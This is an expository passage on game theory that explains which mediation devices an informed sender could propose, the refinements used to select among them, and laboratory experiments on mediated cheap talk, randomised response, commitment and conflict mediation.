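The sender could propose infinitely many devices, but the theorem reduces the test to a single comparison. A communication equilibrium survives if and only if there is a belief q and a best response to q, possibly mixed if several actions tie, that would give every sender type at most its current interim payoff. In other words, there must be an equilibrium of the silent game, with the same belief q for all types, in which no type does better than it does now.

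The proof of one direction uses a device that sends the same message after every report. The receiver learns nothing from the message, so it plays a best response to whatever belief it formed on seeing the proposal. If some type would get more from every such response than it gets in the equilibrium, that type would propose this device, and the equilibrium would fail.

Conversely, suppose a suitable belief and response exist. Whenever the sender proposes an unexpected device, the receiver adopts that belief, ignores the device's messages and plays that response. This is babbling, which is an equilibrium with any device. No type gains from such a proposal, so no type makes it.

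The argument works because players can always ignore a recommendation. A principal who offers a binding contract or shows verifiable evidence is harder to deter, since the other players cannot act as if the contract or evidence did not exist. The beliefs and responses that deter a deviation then have to depend on the deviation.

### The Forges game passes

In the Forges game, every communication equilibrium survives. At belief 1/3 the receiver is indifferent between j1 and j2. If it plays j1 with probability t and j2 otherwise, type H gets 6t and type L gets 6 − 6t, which sum to 6. The two types' payoffs sum to at least 6 at every corner of the pentagon of equilibrium payoffs, and therefore everywhere inside it. So for any device, we can choose t so that type H would get exactly what it gets under the device and type L would get no more than it does under the device.

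Device 3 gives type L 16/3. Type L would prefer silence if the receiver kept its prior belief and played j2, because it would then get 6. But a receiver surprised by a proposal of silence may suspect type L, lower the probability it assigns to type H to 1/3, and play j1 with probability 4/9. Type L would then get only 10/3, and type H would get 8/3, the same as under device 3.

The best devices in the analyst and hiring examples survive without any change in the receiver's belief, because both types of sender do better with them than under silence at the prior.

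### When every equilibrium survives

Koessler and Skreta give a general condition for games with one uninformed receiver. A payoff combination passes the test if it gives every type at least as much as some silent-game equilibrium does. If the set of payoff combinations that pass is convex, every communication equilibrium passes the test.

The argument starts by choosing any type and considering the lottery over actions that the device gives it. Each action in the lottery is a best response to some belief, so the types' payoffs from that action pass the test. By convexity, their average payoffs over the lottery also pass. Since no type gains by claiming to be the chosen type, every type's actual payoff is at least its average payoff from the lottery.

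The condition holds in the Forges game and whenever the sender has transparent motives, meaning that its payoff does not depend on the state. The worst silent-game payoff is then the same for every type, so the receiver can threaten all types with it at once. More generally, every equilibrium survives if one outcome is the worst possible for all types and is an equilibrium of the silent game under some belief. Koessler and Skreta give the example of peace talks, where war is such an outcome.

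The result can allow outcomes that are bad for every sender type. In their small example with transparent motives, both types get 1 under silence and 0 if the device reveals the type. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, because the receiver can respond to any other proposal by becoming certain of one type and taking an action that gives the sender 0. If the sender had to choose the device before learning its type, the receiver would keep its prior belief because the choice could not reveal anything. The sender could then get 1 by choosing silence, so full disclosure would not be an equilibrium.

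Every outcome of ordinary cheap talk also passes the test. The test requires only a reply that is a best response to some belief and gives no type more than it already gets. The receiver's reply to any message in use meets both conditions. A sender whose best device only passes its messages to the receiver can therefore choose that device after learning its type.

### Devices that fail

Some equilibria fail even with a single receiver. In the following game from Koessler and Skreta, the two types are equally likely, and each cell lists the sender's payoff first.

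| Receiver's action | If the sender is type 1 | If the sender is type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | −15, −7 | 5, 3 |
| a2 | 2, −3 | 5, 2 |
| a3 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| a4 | 5, 2 | 2, −3 |
| a5 | 5, 3 | 0, −7 |

Suppose the mediator recommends a5 with probability 4/5 and a1 with probability 1/5 after the report "type 1", and does the reverse after "type 2". This device is honest and obedient. It gives type 1 a payoff of 1 and type 2 a payoff of 4, for an average of 2.5, compared with 2 under silence.

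If the sender proposes silence instead, one of the types gains, no matter what the receiver believes. If the receiver never plays a1, type 1 gets at least 2. The receiver plays a1 only if it is at least 4/5 sure that the sender is type 2, and then the only other action it might play is a2. Type 2 gets 5 from either action.

The sender loses little here, since full disclosure survives and gives both types 5, the most they can get. It is more troubling when the device that is best on average fails, as in an example by Koessler and Skreta with three receivers. A promoter of a new technology is type 1 with probability 3/4 and type 2 otherwise. Type 1 normally gets 3 if the first receiver adopts and 0 if not, while type 2 normally gets 1 if the first receiver does not adopt and 0 if it does. But if the second receiver adopts and the third does not, the promoter suffers a loss whenever the first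 receiver does what the promoter's type would normally want.

The first receiver adopts if it thinks type 1 less than 1/2 likely, the second if it thinks type 1 more than 3/4 likely, and the third if it thinks type 1 more than 7/10 likely. With no mediator they all share the same belief, so the second never adopts without the third and the loss never occurs. A mediator can give them different information and use the loss to punish lies:

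- After the report "type 1", it recommends adoption to all three with probability 1/3, and otherwise only to the second.
- After "type 2", it recommends adoption to the first two.

Type 1 gets 1 by reporting honestly, and type 2 gets 0. Either type would risk the loss by lying. The promoter's average payoff is 3/4, the most any mediator can achieve, compared with 1/4 under silence.

A promoter that already knows it is type 2 would rather propose silence. If the first receiver responds by adopting with probability x, type 2 gets 1 − x, so type 2 is deterred only if the receiver is sure to adopt. But then type 1 would propose silence, because it would get a payoff of 3 instead of 1.

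No device that does better than silence survives. The first receiver follows a recommendation to adopt only if it is at least three times as likely after the report "type 2" as after "type 1". With any device, the payoffs of the two types therefore sum to at most 1. A device survives only if type 2's payoff is at least 1 minus a third of type 1's. Both conditions hold only if type 1 gets 0 and type 2 gets 1, as under silence. Choosing the mediator after learning its type reduces the promoter's average payoff by two thirds.

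Koessler and Skreta conjectured that this could not happen with a single receiver. Daniel Clark disproved the conjecture with a game that has three types and twenty actions. In every game, however, at least one undominated device survives. A device is undominated if no other device makes some type better off without making another worse off. The device that reveals nothing, so that the receiver acts on the prior, always survives, and so does any communication equilibrium that gives every type at least as high a payoff as a surviving one.

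### Which surviving device to expect

The theorem allows the receiver to hold any belief after an unexpected proposal. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, object that a principal could then end up with a mechanism that is worse for all its types than another, only because others would form an unfavorable belief about its type if it proposed the better one. Game theorists address this with restrictions, called refinements, on what the receiver may believe.

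Salamanca, the same economist as the Salamanca Lugo who used virtual payoffs to find the sender's best device, applies several refinements to a simple model in *Mediation Design by an Informed Party*. The state is 1 or 2, and the receiver can choose any number as its action. Each player loses the square of the distance between the action and its own favourite action in that state. Both players want a higher action in state 2 than in state 1.

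In one of his examples, the receiver's favourite actions are 0.5 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, while the sender's are 1 and 2. If state 2 has probability 0.1, the receiver plays 0.75 under silence. Type 1 then loses about 0.06 and type 2 about 1.56, or 0.21 on average. Under full disclosure they would lose 0.25 and 1, or 0.325 on average. Silence is the sender's best device on average, and it passes Koessler and Skreta's test.

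Type 2 would still prefer disclosure, and the receiver seems to have no reason to ignore a mediator who offered it. Neither type gains by lying to that mediator, so the report reveals the state whatever the receiver inferred from the proposal. Myerson calls such a device safe. Salamanca concludes that neither type should accept less than a safe device would give it, which rules out silence here. This condition still allows silence to be mixed with a second device. In state 2, the second device always recommends 1.5. In state 1, it recommends 0.5 with probability 5/6 and 1.5 with probability 1/6. Type 2 loses only 0.25 under the second device, so the mixture is acceptable to it if that device is used with probability at least 3/7. A range of mixtures meets this requirement, and none of the refinements Salamanca considers narrows it further.

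The prediction is sharper if the receiver's two favourite actions are at most twice as far apart as the sender's. If both types would also report honestly under full disclosure, then full disclosure is safe and undominated, which Myerson calls a strong solution. The sender would also choose this device before learning the state.

### When one type wants to pass for the other

If full disclosure would tempt type 2 to claim to be type 1, no safe device exists. For both types, the receiver's favourite action in state 2 is then the worst of the receiver's possible responses, so the receiver can deter any deviation by attributing it to type 2 and taking that action. Every communication equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium when the sender chooses the mediator.

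Salamanca chooses among the equilibria with a test that Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993. Suppose the sender departs from the expected device and announces, "I am type 1". The announcement is credible if type 1 would gain from being believed and type 2 would not. An equilibrium passes if no group of types can make a credible announcement of this kind.

The test can be too strict. It rejects every device in the Forges game, although none was rejected before. A receiver who believed the claim "I am type H" would play j3, which gives both types a payoff of 4. In any communication equilibrium, type H gets at most 10/3 and type L gets at least 4, so only type H would gain from being believed.

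Mylovanov and Tröger's neo-optimum relaxes Farrell's test. A device is a neo-optimum if its payoffs are at least as high, for every type, as some limit of payoffs that pass the test, even if no device can deliver those payoffs. In Salamanca's model, when no device passes the test, the only neo-optimum is the device that is best for type 1, the type that the other wants to imitate.

Suppose, for example, that both players want action 0 in state 1, while in state 2 the sender wants 4 and the receiver wants 10. State 2 has probability 0.3. Type 1's best device always recommends 8 in state 2. In state 1 it recommends 0, except for three times in 28, when it recommends 8. The expected losses are:

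| Device | Type 1's loss | Type 2's loss | Sender's average loss | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (action 3) | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 21 |
| Type 1's best device | 6.9 | 16 | 9.6 | 6 |

A sender who chose before learning the state would choose silence. But under silence, type 1 could credibly announce its type, because action 0 would cut type 1's loss from 9 to 0 and raise type 2's loss from 1 to 16.

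The same announcement is only just credible against type 1's best device, because type 2 loses 16 whether or not it claims "I am type 1". If type 2 lost any more under the device, it would also gain from making the claim, which would then no longer identify type 1. The device's payoffs are therefore a limit of payoffs that pass the test. In this example, the refinement makes the sender worse off on average and the receiver much better off.

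Kim (2017), in *Interim third-party selection in bargaining*, finds a similar pattern when both sides of a dispute have private information about their strength. In a class of such problems, the two sides choose the third party that is best for the strong type and worst for the weak type, because neither side wants to seem weak. This choice makes conflict more likely on average.

Mylovanov and Tröger give a reason to take these predictions seriously even though the predicted outcomes can lower the sender's average payoff. Multiplying one type's payoffs by a constant doesn't change that type's behavior or the neo-optimum, but it can change which device is best on average. The neo-optimum also exists in a broad class of problems, because every solution that meets Myerson's more abstract criterion, the neutral optimum, is a neo-optimum.

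These refinements assume that the receiver works out which types would gain from a proposal and believes the sender accordingly. Koessler and Skreta's theorem assumes much less, so it rules out fewer devices. In equilibrium, an informed sender cannot choose a device that fails their test under any beliefs, but may still choose one that fails only a refinement if the receiver reasons differently.

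## What laboratory experiments find

Economists have tested the theory by paying students to play small communication games, usually with a computer as the mediator. The students were more honest when a mediator added noise, but they gained less from this than the theory predicts. In a game about conflict, mediation didn't make peace more likely.

### Honesty with and without noise

In *Mediated Talk: An Experiment*, Blume and colleagues compared direct talk with talk through a mediator modeled on Myerson's unreliable pigeon. The sender was equally likely to be type s or type t. Each cell lists the sender's payoff first.

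| Receiver's action | If the sender is type s | If the sender is type t |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 110, 120 | 80, 0 |
| Centre | 10, 0 | 10, 120 |
| Right | 60, 100 | 130, 90 |

Without communication, the receiver plays Right and each player has an expected payoff of 95. Type s wants the receiver to recognise it and play Left. But in direct talk, type t would also claim to be s, because Left gives it 80 and Centre only 10. The receiver therefore plays Right in every equilibrium.

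The mediator passed on the message "t" unchanged but replaced "s" with "t" half the time. If the sender is honest, the receiver plays Left after "s". After "t", the receiver puts probability 1/3 on type s and plays Right. Type t expects 130 from honesty and 105 from lying, while type s expects 85 from honesty and 60 from lying. The sender's average payoff rises to 107.5 and the receiver's to 100. Replacing "s" only three times in ten would be better for both players but would leave the receiver indifferent between Right and Centre after "t". Blume and colleagues used more noise to keep the incentives clear.

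Their 2019 working paper reports on 456 students in Hong Kong, who each played 60 rounds as either sender or receiver, with randomly changing partners. Two treatments used direct talk and three used the mediator. The treatments also differed in whether messages named types or actions. The table covers the last ten rounds and combines the treatments, counting the message "Left" as "s" and "Right" as "t".

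| | Direct talk, predicted | Direct talk, observed | Mediator, predicted | Mediator, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type s sends "s" | 100% | 86% | 100% | 99% |
| Type t sends "s" | 100% | 88% | 0% | 25% |
| Receiver answers "s" with Left | 0% | 13% | 100% | 68% |
| Receiver answers "s" with Right | 100% | 74% | 0% | 30% |
| Sender's average payoff | 95 | 80.9 | 107.5 | 85.8 |
| Receiver's average payoff | 95 | 85.6 | 100 | 90.4 |

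Direct talk was fairly informative at first. In the first ten rounds, type t senders admitted their type 39 percent of the time, and receivers played Left against type s 42 percent of the time, close to the 37 percent with the mediator. By the last ten rounds, type t senders admitted their type only 12 percent of the time, and receivers played Left against type s 13 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent with the mediator. Even in the first ten rounds, both players earned more with the mediator than in direct talk (89.2 against 80.5 for the sender, and 90.0 against 84.7 for the receiver).

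Other experiments have found that senders reveal more in direct talk than the theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, find that this persists when senders can write freely instead of choosing a number.

### Whether receivers obey

With the mediator, 72 percent of receivers' responses in the last ten rounds matched the prediction. The most common departure after the message "s" was to play Right instead of Left, which was reasonable given how senders behaved. Left is better only if the probability of type s is at least 9/11. If type s is always honest, that requires type t to lie at most two times in nine, but in the last ten rounds it lied one time in four. The probability of type s after "s" was therefore about 0.80, so Right was worth about 98 to the receiver and Left about 96.

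Receivers also answered "t" with Centre 23 percent of the time, which no belief about the sender's strategy can justify. The mediator turns half of all "s" messages into "t", so the probability of type s after a "t" is at least 1/3, and Centre is optimal only when that probability is below 3/13. In direct talk, however, Centre would be the right answer to an honest "t". Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the participants treated the mediated game as if it were direct talk, which would also explain many of type t's lies.

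In the last ten rounds, the mediator raised each player's average payoff by almost 5 points. That is close to the predicted gain for the receiver but well below the 12.5 predicted for the sender. Even with the mediator, receivers earned less than the 95 points they could have expected by ignoring every message and playing Right.

### Choosing among equilibria

Babbling is an equilibrium with this mediator too, so the honesty and obedience constraints can't explain why most participants avoided it. Blume and colleagues explain this behavior with level-k reasoning, which starts from the literal meaning of the messages. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes the message. A more sophisticated sender does what is best against that receiver, a more sophisticated receiver does what is best against that sender, and so on. In direct talk, type t gains by saying "s"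 to a receiver who believes it, so both types end up saying "s" and the receiver plays Right. With the mediator, honesty is the best strategy against a receiver who believes the sender and allows for the noise, so further reasoning changes nothing.

In the working paper, it made no difference by the end whether messages named types or actions. But in the 2023 article by Blume and colleagues, mediation improved communication when the wording fitted the mediator's rule and failed when it didn't. Level-k reasoning predicted this failure, while several standard criteria for choosing among equilibria, including efficiency, made a different prediction. The incentive constraints are the same whatever the messages are called, so a device can satisfy all of them and still fail because of its wording.

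The experiment tests honesty, obedience and the choice of equilibrium together. Blume and colleagues chose the mediator's rule and explained it to everyone, so the results don't show whether senders would choose a useful mediator themselves.

### When respondents control the noise

In Warner's randomised-response technique, survey respondents privately roll a die that determines which question they answer. *Eliciting private information with noise* (2019) tested the technique with cash rewards for truthful answers. The rewards were large enough to make honesty optimal with the die, but too small to do so under direct questioning. Participants answered more truthfully with the die, even when the truth made them look worse. But the game has many equilibria, and their behaviour fitted partial honesty better than full honesty.

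Partial honesty is a serious problem for a survey because the usual estimate is correct only if everyone follows the die. Suppose 30 percent of people have an embarrassing trait. In the version described earlier, if everyone follows the die, people with the trait say "yes" two times in three and the others say "yes" one time in three, so 43.3 percent say "yes". To estimate the share with the trait, the researcher multiplies the share of "yes" answers by three and subtracts one. If a fifth of the people who should say "yes" say "no" instead, the share of "yes" answers falls to 34.7 percent and the estimate falls to 4 percent. If the researcher asked directly and a fifth of those with the trait lied, the estimate would be 24 percent.

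More honesty also does not necessarily mean more information, because the die makes answers less informative. In an earlier version of the experiment, Blume, Lai and Lim (2013) found that randomisation made truthful answers more frequent but significantly reduced the information in the answers. Their model had predicted no reduction.

People without the trait may also lie. John, Loewenstein and colleagues ran nine experiments for *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (2018) and found that respondents worried others would read an innocent answer as an admission. In most experiments, randomized response gave lower estimates than direct questions, and in several it was less accurate.

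A mediator avoids part of this problem by adding the noise after the respondent answers. In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder study employees who might report misconduct but fear retaliation. Their theory predicts that randomised response fails because it gives employees the same incentives as a direct question. A survey that itself changes some of the answers should work better because employees can't undo the noise. According to Blume and colleagues' summary of the results, this kind of mediation improved communication in the laboratory, though randomised response also did better than predicted.

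These survey experiments mainly test honesty. Randomised response makes no recommendation, so it provides no test of obedience.

### Senders who can commit

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the stronger commitment that Bayesian persuasion assumes. The sender chose a reporting rule before learning the state, but with some probability could secretly revise it afterwards. By varying this probability, the experiment covered the range from direct talk to full persuasion. The central bank's independence plays a similar role in the example of weak institutions.

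The experimenters also varied whether the sender's messages were verifiable. In theory, commitment gives the receiver more information when messages are unverifiable and less when they are verifiable. In the earlier example of a prosecutor and a judge, the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. If the prosecutor can't commit and messages are unverifiable, the judge learns nothing. If the prosecutor can't commit but can only prove the truth or stay silent, the prosecutor proves guilt whenever possible, so the judge infers innocence from silence and learns everything.

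With full commitment, the result is the same whether or not messages are verifiable. If they are verifiable, the prosecutor can promise to stay silent about all guilty defendants and three in seven innocent ones, and to prove the innocence of the rest. When the prosecutor is silent, the probability of guilt is then 1/2, and the judge convicts 60 percent of all defendants, as with the best unverifiable signal. Commitment therefore increases the information that reaches the judge when messages are unverifiable and decreases it when they are verifiable.

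Fréchette and colleagues found both effects. Frechette (2017), in slides on early results, also reported that senders gave more information when receivers were harder to persuade, as the theory predicts. But some senders were "commitment blind" and acted as if they could not commit. They revealed too much when messages were verifiable and too little when messages were unverifiable, so the amount of information differed between the two cases, although the theory predicts no difference.

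This experiment tests whether people can use commitment to design a signal. The sender reports to nobody, so the experiment doesn't test whether senders are honest with a mediator.

### A mediator between two rivals

In mediation experiments, a computer does the randomising, so participants don't have to design a signal. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) used this approach to test a model of conflict that Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani built on an idea of Myerson's. Two players dispute a resource worth 100. Each is strong or weak and knows only its own strength. If they fight, the resource shrinks to 70. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, and players of equal strength get 35 each.

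A weak player would always accept an equal split. But if half of all players are strong, a strong player with no further information expects 52.5 from fighting, so it rejects a split that gives it 50. A mediator who wants peace can ask both players for their strength in confidence and then propose a division or refuse to mediate. If it refuses, or if either player rejects the proposal, they fight. The best rule depends on how many players are strong:

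| Reports | If half of players are strong | If a third of players are strong |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 | 70–30 with probability 3/4, otherwise refuse |
| Both strong | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise refuse | Refuse |
| Predicted frequency of peace | 87.5% | 77.8% |

The refusals discourage weak players from claiming to be strong. When half the players are strong, the rule also keeps a strong player who hears "50–50" from learning whether its rival is strong or weak.

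Casella and colleagues ran twelve sessions with twelve participants each, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. The participants played 20 rounds of direct talk, in which both players sent messages and then made demands, and 20 rounds with a computer mediator that followed the best rule. They also played rounds in which the mediator was another participant who had not committed to any rule.

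| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half strong: weak players who admit weakness | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Half strong: frequency of peace | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| A third strong: weak players who admit weakness | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| A third strong: frequency of peace | 49% | 40% | 46% |

The computer mediator roughly doubled the share of weak players who admitted their weakness, but peace was no more frequent than with direct talk. Human mediators did significantly worse than direct talk. The theory predicts they will do worse than the computer, because a mediator who can't commit to refusing has trouble deterring false claims of strength.

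### Why more honesty did not bring more peace

Weak players still claimed to be strong fairly often, so the computer refused to mediate more often than it would have if everyone had been honest. Strong players also rejected many equal splits. When half the players were strong, strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals they received.

Such rejections can be rational because, if everyone is honest, the best rule leaves strong players indifferent between accepting an equal split and fighting. A strong player who hears "50–50" puts probability 4/7 on a strong rival, so the expected payoff from fighting is 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, the same as from accepting. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, the rival is slightly more likely to be weak, and the expected payoff from fighting rises to about 50.3. Casella and colleagues prove that under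 this rule, any expected dishonesty makes it optimal for honest strong players to reject every equal split.

Even if every player reported honestly, disputes might end peacefully less often than predicted. If strong players expect one another to reject equal splits, a strong player can't prevent a fight with a strong rival by accepting, but can win 70 from a weak rival by rejecting. Strong players therefore do best to reject, and weak players are still willing to report honestly. Only 56 percent of disputes end peacefully in this equilibrium. Other equilibria under the same rule involve less honesty and even less peace.

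Given how often weak players were honest, peace was more frequent than the equilibria under this rule predict. In any equilibrium with partial honesty, strong players never accept 50, but participants playing that role accepted it almost 60 percent of the time. Casella and colleagues found little evidence that risk aversion was the reason. A simpler explanation is that mistakes in either direction reduced the players' payoffs very little. Only 5 of the 72 participants in these sessions always played as the most peaceful equilibrium requires.

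When a third of players were strong, the computer's rule did not conceal any information, and players who had reported honestly would not have gained by rejecting its proposals even if a few others had lied. But strong players often claimed to be weak and then rejected what the computer proposed. Their expected payoff was the same as if they had reported honestly and followed its proposal, but their lies led to fights that their weak rivals lost.

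The experiment tests honesty and obedience when both sides have private information and can reject a proposal. It doesn't show whether a less ambitious rule would have done better. Casella and colleagues calculate such a rule for the case where half of players are strong. The mediator always proposes 70–30 if the reports differ and 50–50 if both are weak. If both are strong, it proposes 50–50 with probability 1/5 and otherwise refuses. Peace is predicted 80 percent of the time instead of 87.5. But under this rule, a strong player who hears "50–50" knows that its rival also claimed to be strong. If strong players report honestly and accept such proposals from one another, accepting remains optimal unless more than three quarters of weak players lie.
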